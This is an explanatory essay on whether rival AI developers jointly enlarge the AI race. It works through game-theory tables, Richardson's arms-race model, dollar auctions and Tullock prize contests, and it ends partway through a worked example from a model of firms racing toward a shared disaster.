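# Competitors as collaborators in an AI race: how rivals enlarge the contest together, and what that means for slowing it

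## What does it mean to call competitors in an AI race collaborators?

In an AI race, companies and states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each gains by being ahead of the others. People usually describe these developers as opponents, and less often as collaborators, in the sense that they produce the race together because each one's effort raises the stakes, spending and pace for the others.

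Suppose two companies, A and B, each spend $10 billion a year on AI. B raises its spending to $15 billion, and A matches it so as not to fall behind. Having lost its lead, B goes up to $20 billion, and A matches it again. Neither company has gained on the other, but their combined spending has doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion a year. The scale of the contest (the total effort, money and capability that all the rivals commit, as opposed to who is ahead) has doubled with it. Joint escalation is growth in this scale that results from the rivals' combined moves, whether or not any of them intends it.

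The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two real AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The leading companies at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and several Chinese developers compete with them. Some of these rivals have also been each other's customers and suppliers, in what Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) called a "symbiotic AI ecosystem".

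### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls A and B collaborators might be making any of these claims:

- Enlargement: each rival's moves enlarge the contest that the others face.
- Shared gain: the rivals all do better in a larger contest than in a smaller one, perhaps at the expense of outsiders.
- Cooperation: the rivals cooperate, openly or tacitly, to enlarge the contest.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A and B might both regret the extra $20 billion and wish they were back at $10 billion each, in which case they have enlarged the contest without a shared gain. Or both might make a fortune from a boom they never discussed, which is shared gain without cooperation.

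A rival enlarges the race if its presence causes the other to spend more. Two budgets rising together don't establish this, because cheaper chips or a promising research result could have raised both. One has to know what A would have spent without B. *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, an article by the business-school professors Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff in the magazine strategy+business, defines a player's added value as the total value created with that player in the game minus the total created without that player. The same subtraction can be applied to spending. If A and B each spend $20 billion, but A would have spent only $10 billion without B, then B accounts for $30 billion of the $40 billion total. Of that, $20 billion is B's own money and $10 billion is the extra that B led A to spend. The enlargement claim is only about the extra $10 billion, which would be zero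 if A had been planning to spend $20 billion anyway.

Commentators on AI have made the claim without doing the arithmetic. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, warns that Americans who want to outrun China may create the race they said they were trying to avoid. An article in Lawfare points to a different mechanism, which is that knowledge leaks, so competitors often catch up sooner when the leader speeds up.

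To say that competitors share a gain from a bigger race is to say that each company is better off than it would be in a smaller one. A company's continued expansion is not evidence that it gains, since people also bid in ruinous auctions. A high share price does not settle the question either, unless we know what the company would be worth in a smaller race and how heavily its owners weigh the risk of a disaster.

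Politics offers some evidence that companies benefit from having rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies used the race with China to head off regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. But this gain is one-sided and comes from having a rival to point to, which is not quite the same as gaining from a larger race. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) connects the two. She argues that the us-versus-them framing that wins government support at home also gives China a reason to join the race.

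Some people inside the companies talk as though they do not gain at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. If they mean it, they are describing a trap. (Companies that were doing nicely out of the race would have some reason to talk this way too, so the words alone do not settle much.)

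The claim that rivals cooperate is a claim about how they act. The clearest evidence would be an agreement, a joint campaign or messages between them. Tacit cooperation leaves fewer traces, and its main sign is a company making a sacrifice that benefits it only if its rivals reciprocate.

The purpose of the cooperation also matters, because rivals can cooperate to restrain a race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) urges the leading AI companies to work together on safety, and notes that people inside those companies worry this would attract antitrust regulators. A safety pact between them would be collaboration in the ordinary sense, but it would not show that rivals cooperate to make the race bigger.

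### Three small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference between these claims easier to see. A player is anyone who makes a choice. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, such as profit, prestige and fear of a disaster. A player's best reply is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. The players' actions form an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, so nobody can do better by changing course alone. John Nash proposed equilibrium as a general solution for games in 1951 (Roger Myerson, 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*).

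The games below are non-cooperative in the technical sense that A and B have no means of binding themselves to an agreement, which does not mean that they must hurt each other. According to a background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, cooperative game theory starts from the binding agreements that players could make, while non-cooperative game theory starts from each player's available strategies and preferences over the outcomes.

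In each game, each company either holds its effort at its current level or expands it. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Game | Both hold | Only A expands | Only B expands | Both expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Shared gain | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 (outsiders lose 6) |

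In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to hold or expand. If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by expanding. If B expands, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by expanding. A should therefore expand either way, and so should B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

This is what many people mean by an AI race. *AI Racing* (Raemon, 2024), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines racing in nearly these terms, as a situation where several actors each have an incentive to advance AI capabilities, even if everyone would be better off if none of them did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a version that concerns safety. A company gets ahead by spending less on responsible development, and its competitors cut their own safety spending to catch up. This can continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

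The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. If B holds, A gets 4 by holding and 3 by expanding. If B expands, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by expanding. A's best reply is therefore to do whatever B does, and the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both companies hold and get 4 each and one in which both expand and get 1 each. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will hold with probability p, then holding is worth 4p on average and expanding is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding is better when p is above one half.

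In an essay for Time, the researcher Katja Grace gave one reason to think that AI has payoffs like these. In a classic arms race, one side could at least in theory get ahead and win. But the winner of an AI race may be the advanced AI itself, and in that case a company can lose by rushing even if its rivals stand still.

In the shared-gain game, expanding brings A 4 instead of 2 if B holds, and 3 instead of 1 if B expands. So both expand, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But here they each get 3, more than the 2 they would each get if both held. Of the three games, only this one fits the shared-gain claim. When both expand instead of holding, the two companies gain 2 between them and outsiders lose 6, a net loss of 4.

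Each company's expansion still hurts the other. B's expansion lowers A's payoff by one point whatever A does (from 2 to 1 if A holds, and from 4 to 3 if A expands), and A would most like to expand alone. When both expand, both come out ahead only because expanding gains a company 2 points and takes 1 from its rival. So all the companies can gain from the race even while each wishes the others would drop out. A would welcome B's expansion only if the payoffs were different. For example, if expanding alone gave a company 2.5 points instead of 4, an expanding A would prefer that B expand too, because A would then get 3.

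The rivals in the shared-gain game also don't need to cooperate. Each expands for its own reasons, and would do so even if it had no contact with the other. So even without collusion, we would expect everyone in the industry to grow rich from the race. Cooperation helps explain only what no company would do alone, as when several split the cost of a lobbying campaign that none would fund by itself.

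The games capture enlargement less well. In the opening story, A raised its budget because B had. Of the three games, only the stag hunt works this way, since B's expansion changes A's best reply from holding to expanding. In the other two, A expands whatever B does. Games with only two choices also can't show budgets rising gradually in response to each other, which requires models in which effort varies by degree.

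"Both expand" is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer who watches two companies expand cannot tell which game they are in. Grace makes a similar point in a 2026 post for AI Impacts. She writes that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not put them in a game where going fast is the best selfish move, just as playing chess does not put people in a chess tournament. The people building AI may simply have a bad strategy. This matters in practice because people who say "it's a race" often go on to excuse serious harm to others, or to give up on coordinating with rivals they assume won't change course. Whether either response is justified depends on the payoffs. These include each developer's private estimate of the danger, so it is hard to tell from behavior alone which table the AI race most resembles.

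### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the AI industry. During the Cold War, the historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson (1980), in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, asked his fellow socialists to stop looking for a single aggressor behind the danger of nuclear war. He suggested that they consider two hostile blocs, "interlocked by their oppositions", drifting towards war out of something like inertia. He used "exterminism" for the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards the extermination of multitudes.

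In the essay's second part, which Verso Books reposted as *Notes on Exterminism, The Last Stage of Civilization (Part 2)* (2016), Thompson described how every effort by one bloc to dominate provoked an equal counter-force in the other, so that "both powers grow through confrontation". He quoted the social scientist Gregory Bateson, who compared the process to addiction, in that each act of deterrence postpones disaster but leaves both sides stronger, and the explosion worse if it comes. Thompson thought the ruling groups would eventually need a permanent war crisis to justify their privileges and silence dissent.

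Thompson describes both enlargement and shared gain, though many of the losers, such as the US taxpayer and the Soviet consumer, live on the gainers' own side. He expressly declined to add cooperation, writing that he did not mean "an intention or criminal foresight in the prime actors". He also expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, but they did not.

Mary Kaldor made a related argument in *The Imaginary War*, that deterrence served to sustain American and Soviet political dominance, not to avoid war. She later extended this idea by distinguishing two kinds of war. In a contest of wills, each side tries to crush the other. In a mutual enterprise, she writes in her openDemocracy essay *Reconceptualising war*, defeating the enemy is the justification for fighting, not the goal. The parties may reinforce each other while still believing they are in a contest. She adds that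 most wars are probably a mixture of the two.

*In Defence of New Wars* (Kaldor, 2013) draws a distinction that can be checked against how a war develops. Contests of wills tend towards extremes because each side is trying to win, while mutual enterprises, in which each side gains from the violence itself, tend to spread and drag on. The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A company that expects one decisive lead to settle everything is in something like a contest of wills, while a company that does well from the investment and political favour the race attracts is closer to being in a mutual enterprise.

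The best-known objections are in Fred Halliday's *The Ends of Cold War*, which lists Thompson and Kaldor among several left-wing writers who saw the Cold War itself as a "system" that both sides used to keep control of their own domains. Halliday granted that domestic interests explained part of the conflict, but he thought they could not account for its depth or length. Capitalism and communism were different ways of organising a society, and each side hoped its system would prevail across the whole world and denied that the other's was legitimate. For Halliday, the events of 1989 showed that the rivalry had been real, because the conflict was ending as one side's social system gave way to the other's. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the hostility was for show, but a weaker one to the claim that ruling groups on both sides benefited from the contest while it lasted.

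Business writers offered a more optimistic version of this idea in the 1990s. *Co-opetition* (Nalebuff and Brandenburger, 1997) argues that the metaphor of business as war is often misleading. Its title combines "cooperation" and "competition" because businesses cooperate with customers, suppliers and others to create value, and compete over how to divide it. The book emphasizes the "complementor", a business that makes your product more valuable, as Intel's chips did for Microsoft's software.

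This idea applies only loosely to AI companies, because a complementor is by definition the opposite of a competitor. In one of Brandenburger and Nalebuff's examples, the glass in a laptop screen is worth as much as the whole laptop, because the laptop can't be made without it. Yet any one glass maker adds only pennies of value, because others could replace it. By the same reasoning, one of several similar AI companies may add little to the industry's value while adding a great deal to its spending.

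*How Your Enemy Will Help You* (2021), by the same two authors, describes how President Kennedy proposed a joint moon mission to Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 and raised the idea again at the United Nations two years later. The joint mission never happened, though the two countries did work together in space in 1975. Kennedy was proposing cooperation between rivals, but it would have lessened the race to the moon, so the episode belongs with cooperation to restrain.

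In AI, the idea seems to have no founding text. Its parts appear separately, in essays and blog posts that don't cite a common source. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) denied that there was an AI arms race, but he was writing about military competition, and he worried that the mere perception of a race would lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Alberto Romero described the competitors as partners in his July 2023 essay *There's No AI Race*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had just founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the "safe and responsible development" of the most capable AI models, and Romero took this as the latest sign that the four had always been on the same team. He wrote that they competed for business but cared much less about outperforming each other than about growing together, safe from outside threats.

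Romero argued that "if all participants win it, it is not a race." The shared-gain game is a counterexample. Both companies win in the sense that they prefer the larger contest, but each would do better still by being the only one to expand. His evidence also has a gap. A safety forum is open cooperation, but on its face it is cooperation to restrain the race. To count it as cooperation to enlarge the race, one would need to show that the safety work was a cover for enlarging it or had that effect.

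A more recent use of the Forum fits his argument better. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs in violation of the owner's terms to gain an edge. In this case, the companies are protecting their growth together against an outside threat. This could either shrink or enlarge the contest, because less copying would slow the Chinese developers but also protect the returns that pay for the American companies' next round of spending.

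## How can one competitor's effort enlarge the contest for all?

Suppose company B spends an extra billion dollars and company A responds with an extra half a billion. B then adds a quarter of a billion, and the increases soon shrink to almost nothing. But if each company responds to every extra billion with more than a billion of its own, spending grows until something else stops it. The best-known model of this process is about armies.

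### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson was a physicist and a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. While there he began to write down the causes of war as equations, as Smith recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). His model follows the armaments of two countries, x and y, over time. With some of the letters changed, it is:

dx/dt = ry − αx + g

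dy/dt = sx − βy + h

The left side of the first line is the rate at which the first country's armaments grow. The number r measures how strongly that country reacts to the other's armaments. The number α, which Richardson called "fatigue", measures how much the cost of existing armaments slows further growth. The last term, g, is grievance, which is positive if the country is dissatisfied with its rival and negative if it is content. The second line has the same terms for the second country.

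If two identical countries each have a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 5, and neither reacts to the other, each builds until its armaments reach 5, where fatigue cancels grievance. If each also reacts to the other with a strength of 0.5, they settle at 10 each, since 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 5 = 0. At a strength of 0.9, they settle at 50 each. At 1.1, they never settle, because when both have armaments of X, each country's armaments grow at a rate of 0.1X + 5, which increases as X does.

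In general, armaments settle at a stable level if αβ is greater than rs, meaning that fatigue outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other. If rs is greater, there is no stable level, and armaments that start high enough grow without limit.

This can happen even between countries that wish each other well. Suppose the reaction is still 1.1, but both countries are content, with a grievance of −5. Armaments shrink if each country starts with 40 but grow if each starts with 60, because fear of what the other already has then outweighs the goodwill. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blamed on aggression was really defensiveness.

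Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The lecture notes reproduce his figures, which show the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rising from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the size of the total. The four points lay close to a straight line, as the model predicts, and the line reached zero increase at a total of about £195 million. He concluded that goodwill between the two alliances would have been just enough to offset £195 million of defense spending, but they were already spending £199 million in 1909.

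Four points are weak evidence, and other processes could have produced the same curve. Smith points out that spending also grows exponentially if a domestic arms industry pushes it up in each country, or if both countries are responding to a third. Later researchers who estimated the equations found little evidence that countries react to each other in a stable way. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

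The outcome also depends heavily on what each country reacts to. Richardson tried a version in which each responds to the gap between the other's armaments and its own, and in that version armaments always settle at a stable level. Identical countries that want only to keep up with each other have no gap to respond to, so each ends up where it would have been alone. For them to enlarge the contest, at least one has to want to be ahead, as B did when it kept raising its budget to regain its lead over A.

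The number of rivals matters too. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable. For example, if fatigue is 1 and each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, two countries settle but three do not, because each country's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue. This is a reason to be careful with two-company accounts of AI, which has more than two serious developers.

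The fatigue term is the part of the model that fits AI worst. Warships are expensive to maintain, so a big navy limits further building. Data centers are also expensive to maintain, but they can bring in revenue and investors, so a company's existing capacity may speed up its growth. If that effect were strong enough, a company could keep expanding even without rivals.

### Strategic complements

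Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Companies do think about what they spend, so we need a reason why one company's spending would make it sensible for another to spend more.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term "strategic complements" for such cases in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Two companies' efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one increases the other's gain from additional effort. Each company's best reply, graphed against the other's effort, then slopes upward. If more effort by one reduces that gain, the efforts are strategic substitutes and the best replies slope downward.

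Suppose companies A and B each do best by spending $4 billion plus 60 cents for every dollar the other spends. They are in equilibrium when each spends $10 billion. Now A finds a promising research result and wants to spend $1 billion more whatever B does. B responds by spending an extra $0.6 billion, A responds to that with another $0.36 billion, and so on, until their combined spending has risen by $2.5 billion. A's original increase accounts for $1 billion of this, and the other $1.5 billion comes from the two companies responding to each other.

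The total rise is the first push divided by one minus the slope of the best replies. If each company responded with 90 cents on the dollar, the same $1 billion push would add $10 billion in total, and at a full dollar the replies would never shrink. The requirement that replies shrink is Richardson's condition again. In his model, the line along which the first country's armaments stay constant has slope r/α, and the system settles if the two countries' slopes multiply to less than one.

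The same arithmetic applies when both companies respond to an outside event. Suppose cheaper chips led A and B each to want to spend an extra $1 billion, before either responded to the other. Their combined spending would then rise by $5 billion. The chips would have set off the increase, but $3 billion of it would come from the rivals' responses to each other.

In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) derives such a relationship for AI in cybersecurity. An attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defender's AI. More defensive AI gives the attacker more to wear down, so the defender's investment raises the return on the attacker's. But as defense grows, the attacker's best level of investment can rise and then fall, because attacks yield little against a strong enough defense. The race in the model eventually settles, sometimes with both sides spending heavily. The model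 is theoretical and concerns two sides with opposite aims, so it applies only loosely to two companies selling similar products.

Whether effort by AI companies is a complement or a substitute probably depends on who is responding. A company just behind the leader may be able to take the lead with one more push, while a company far behind may do better to save its money. Apple, for instance, did not follow when Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply raised their AI spending from 2023, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). In the bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017), risk-averse players' actions are complements if conflict does them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Many people in AI believe the first-mover advantage is large, which would make complements more likely, but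 it is less clear that they think conflict would do little harm.

When efforts are complements, a race can also start between players who would both rather avoid one. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* by Baliga and Sjöström (2004), players A and B are almost certainly in a stag hunt, but there is a small chance that either is a type that arms regardless of what the other does. B may then arm in case A is that type, and A may arm because B might be arming out of fear. Both may therefore arm even when neither is that type.

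If each side's best reply to the other's spending follows a curve rather than a straight line, the two curves can cross more than once, and the contest can settle at either low or high spending. It is then a stag hunt in which each side chooses how much to spend instead of choosing between two options. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns can have this effect, and that arms control might then move countries from the high level of spending to the low one.

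### The dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik published a game in which two people can have a good reason for every move and still both lose money. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes an auction for a dollar in which the losing bidder also pays. Suppose A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25. If A stops, A loses 20 cents, but if A bids 30 cents and B gives up, A gains 70 cents. So A bids, and B faces the same choice. Once both bids pass 50 cents, the auctioneer is making a profit. When A is at 95 cents and B is at a dollar, A can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if B stops. B then has the same reason to bid $1.10. The money already bid is gone either way, so each bidder is deciding whether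 to risk another 10 cents for a chance at a dollar.

Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". He recommended playing at a party, when spirits were high and people were slow to calculate, so his results may be weak evidence of how sober bidders behave. Classroom auctions have produced higher payments. Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, report one run by J. Keith Murnighan in which the winner paid $54 for a $20 bill, and an extreme case in which the winner paid $2,000.

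Laboratory results are milder. Morone and colleagues had 48 people play ten rounds of bidding for a prize worth one euro, either alone or in teams of two. In their equilibrium, the first bidder offers one cent and the other stays out. Individuals and teams both bid far more than that, but teams bid less than individuals, and bidding escalated less as players gained experience. The team result is mildly encouraging because companies make decisions in groups. But it is less certain than it looks, because each condition had only eight pairs of opponents and the statistical tests treat each pair's ten rounds as independent.

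Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a much larger live version. Their 1,395 participants each played 30 rounds against one opponent, either another person or an AI agent. The prize was 100 points, and both players paid their own bids. The median pair's average closing price was 50 points. At that price, if the loser stopped at 45, the two players together paid 95 points for a prize of 100. About 14% of pairs averaged above 100. Prices fell over the 30 rounds, as in the smaller experiment.

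For the typical participant, a little over half of the price they added came from raising their own bid when they were already ahead. No move by the opponent forced them to do this, though some may have hoped to scare the opponent off. So even in a game designed to trap people into responding to each other, much of the escalation was not a response. (Participants also could not lose money, as a negative balance just meant no bonus. This made overbidding cheaper for them than it would be for a company.)

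Theorists disagree about whether the dollar auction is a trap for rational players. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) found that it is not a trap when budgets are limited. If both players have $2.50 and bid in nickels, the first should open at 60 cents and the second should not bid.

One can see why by working backwards from $2.50, a bid that nobody can top. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win the dollar, so the other player cannot outlast them. By the same reasoning, a player at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach the safe position of $1.55. A rival who has bid nothing would have to bid at least $1.55 to beat this, which is more than the dollar is worth, so the first player gets the dollar for 60 cents. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, "is not innately a trap"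 and exploits some irrationality in the bidders.

Without a known limit, bidders have no last step to work back from. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) argues that escalation can be rational in an endless auction, and that "nobody ever bids" is not an equilibrium, since anyone could then open and take the dollar cheaply. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, studied the game in its original form and found that the bidders pay at most a dollar on average in every equilibrium. But in many equilibria, two bidders can escalate until they lose the whole expected gain. In others, a third bidder keeps leapfrogging the top two, and all three keep some of the gain.

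Like bidders in the dollar auction, AI companies that lose don't get back what they spent on training a model. They also have no agreed limit on how much anyone can raise, which makes O'Neill's solution hard to use. But the company that comes second in AI still has a product to sell and data centers to rent out. Another difference is that the prize in the dollar auction is fixed at a dollar, so bidding more can't create anything.

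### A contest for a share of a prize

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a lottery, in which buying more tickets improves a player's chances. In the version used here, each rival gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

Let A spend a and B spend b on a prize of 100. A's net gain is its share of the prize minus what it spent:

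100a/(a + b) − a

One more unit of effort brings A an extra 100b/(a + b)² and costs 1, so A's best reply is to spend until the gain equals the cost. The rivals are identical, so we can look for an equilibrium with a = b. The condition becomes 100/(4a) = 1, which gives a = 25. Each spends 25, gets half the prize, and nets 25.

Together, the two rivals spent half of the prize's value competing over how to divide it. If each had spent 1 instead, they would still have split the prize evenly and netted 49 each.

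B's effort in this contest is a complement to A's when B spends little, but a substitute when B spends a lot. As B's spending rises from 9 to 25, A's best reply rises from 21 to 25, but it falls to 16 if B spends 64.

### When the prize grows with effort

Now suppose that every unit of effort, by either rival, adds k to the prize. The prize is 100 + k(a + b), and A's net gain is:

(100 + k(a + b)) × a/(a + b) − a = 100a/(a + b) − (1 − k)a

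The right-hand side is the same as in the original contest, except that A gets back k for every unit of effort it spends, so each unit reduces its payoff by only 1 − k. In equilibrium, 100/(4a) = 1 − k, so each rival spends 100/(4(1 − k)).

| Growth per unit of effort (k) | Each spends | Total effort | Prize | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 25 |
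| 0.8 | 125 | 250 | 300 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 500 | 550 | 25 |

At k = 0.5, each rival spends 50 for half of a prize of 150, and nets 25. Total effort has doubled and the prize has grown by half, but neither rival is better off. At k = 0.9, total effort is ten times the original and each rival still nets 25. The rivals spend everything they would have gained from the larger prize on competing for it. An outside observer would see a large and growing market, and could easily conclude that the companies were profiting from each other's spending.

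They would both do better with a smaller contest. Together they net 100 − (1 − k)(a + b), which falls as total effort rises for any k below 1. With k at 0.5, if both cut back from 50 to 10, the prize would shrink to 110 and each would net 45. If A then raised its effort to 35 while B stayed at 10, A would net about 60 and B about 17. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to hold back, but each could gain more by breaking it while the other kept to it.

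Above k = 1, each unit of effort adds more than one unit to the prize, so the rivals' combined gain rises with their combined effort and they share an interest in expansion. With k at 1.2, each nets 60 if both spend 50, and 70 if both spend 100. k = 1 therefore separates a trap, in which the rivals enlarge a contest both would prefer to shrink, from a common interest that would justify calling them collaborators.

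The simple equilibrium also breaks down once k reaches 1. At k = 1 a rival effectively gets back all the effort it puts in, so it always wants to add a bit more to increase its share. Above 1, it gets back more than it puts in and gains share as well, so no amount of effort is enough. Something outside the model has to set a limit, such as the supply of chips, electricity or money. The limit on money is high for now, as the capital spending of five large cloud companies in 2026 was heading for more than $700 billion, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026).

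Even above the line, A doesn't benefit from B's effort in itself. If k is 1.2 and A stays at 50 while B goes from 50 to 100, A's net gain falls from 60 to about 43. This is because A gets back exactly the growth its own effort caused, and B's effort affects A only by shrinking A's share of the original 100. So the shared gain is of the same kind as in the third of the earlier small games.

Extra effort is unlikely to enlarge a prize at the same rate forever. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, studied prizes that grow by less with each addition to total effort. In his main model, the rivals always put in more total effort than would be best for them as a group.

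In his worked example, the prize equals twice the square root of total effort. Until total effort reaches 1, extra effort raises the prize by more than the effort itself, so k is in effect above 1, and after that it is below 1. The rivals would do best together by stopping at 1, where the prize is 2 and their combined net gain is 1. Two rivals in fact go on to 2.25, where the prize is 3 and the combined net gain is only 0.75. As more rivals join, total effort and the prize both approach 4, and the net gain disappears.

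Chung explains the overshoot by noting that, at the joint optimum, a little more effort by one rival barely changes the combined net gain but gives that rival a larger share of it. So a contest can start out benefiting all the rivals and become a trap as it grows, even if none of them changes its behavior. Evidence that everyone in the industry gained during the early years of a boom would therefore not show whether the industry is now past the joint optimum.

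Chung also found that rivals can spend too little if their shares depend only weakly on effort, because each pays to enlarge a prize that the others will share. AI companies might be in this position if market share depended mostly on luck or on who already had the customers. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, let players decide whether to enter before they choose their effort. They found that the usual result, in which more potential rivals waste more of the prize, holds only when the participants are relatively weak. Chung calls his joint optimum "socially efficient", but it includes only the contestants' gains and losses. Customers might want a bigger contest, and people who bear its risks might want a smaller one.

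### Does the AI prize grow?

By improving AI, one company can open new markets and enlarge the prize for every company selling it. Gui and Dai (2026) suggest in *Power Couple* that near today's frontier the market value of greater capability may grow at least as fast as the energy needed to reach it, though this is an assumption of their model, and energy is only one of the costs. They also describe a flywheel in which wider use produces more data, which improves the AI further. But they note that competition reduces profit margins. If two companies double the usefulness of AI and then cut their prices to win customers from each other, most of the gain goes to the customers, and the companies' prize may hardly grow.

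A company's accounts can make k look higher than it is. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simplified rule that AI investment pays off when yearly revenue covers running costs, wear on the equipment and the cost of capital. By this rule, $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years and is financed at 10% a year must earn $30 billion a year on top of its running costs. For k to be above 1, that revenue has to be new to the industry. If a company takes the whole $30 billion from a rival, its investment pays off but the prize doesn't grow. The same paper describes the big cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since those that don't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers.

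Investors' beliefs can also enlarge the prize for a while. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on those companies' computers, and the rising cost of training then helps justify a higher valuation at the next funding round. While this lasts, k can be above 1 for anyone who sells their shares in time, but if the expected profits never come, it will prove to have been lower for those who kept theirs.

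Discoveries may be a third way for one competitor's effort to enlarge the prize. Chung gives research as an example of a prize that grows with everyone's effort, because knowledge from all the contestants can make the winner's monopoly more valuable. In AI, a published method or an employee who changes jobs can carry one company's discovery to the rest. But a discovery that everyone soon has gives no company an advantage, so the spread of discoveries can enlarge the prize while making each company less willing to pay for them.

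The Tullock contest leaves out several features of AI that could move the line. It assumes identical rivals who choose their effort once, simultaneously, while AI companies differ greatly in wealth and watch each other for years. It also divides the prize smoothly, so a company with 40% of the effort gets 40% of the reward. If the first company to reach some level of capability took nearly everything, small differences in effort would matter more and companies would fight harder over shares. The prize also can only be good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds a disaster that would hit everyone, and separates its effect from that of the contest for the prize. If effort brings such a disaster closer, an industry with a k above 1 in dollars could still be in a trap.

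## How far do two rivals push a dangerous technology before they stop?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask how far two competing firms will go if nobody enforces anything and further progress might ruin them both.

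### Two firms and one disaster

In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has already built. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

Progress also brings a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. It depends only on the frontier, which is the more advanced firm's technology, and it never falls as the frontier advances. One can picture the disaster happening when the frontier crosses a threshold somewhere ahead. The hazard rate drops to zero once both firms have stopped, but if A stops and B goes on, A is still in danger.

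Fudenberg and Koh also assume that when a rival advances, the percentage by which a little more technology raises a firm's own profit either stays the same or rises. If it rises, the two firms' efforts are strategic complements in percentage terms. A firm's share in the Tullock contest behaves this way. If A and B have each put in 10, one more unit from A raises A's share by about 5%. If B has put in 30, the same unit raises A's share by about 7%, because A starts with a smaller share.

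Going on a little longer raises all of a firm's later profits but risks losing them all in a disaster, so the gain should be measured as a percentage of those profits. The firm gains by going on as long as this percentage return is above the hazard rate. The discount rate doesn't affect the comparison because it shrinks the gain and the loss alike. Impatience therefore can't explain why firms in this model go too far.

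### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not estimates for AI. Let each firm's technology start at 0 and rise by 1 a year, and let its profit follow the formula:

log profit = 0.2 ln(1 + own technology) − 0.1 ln(1 + rival's technology)

The hazard rate is 0.02 a year for as long as either firm is developing.

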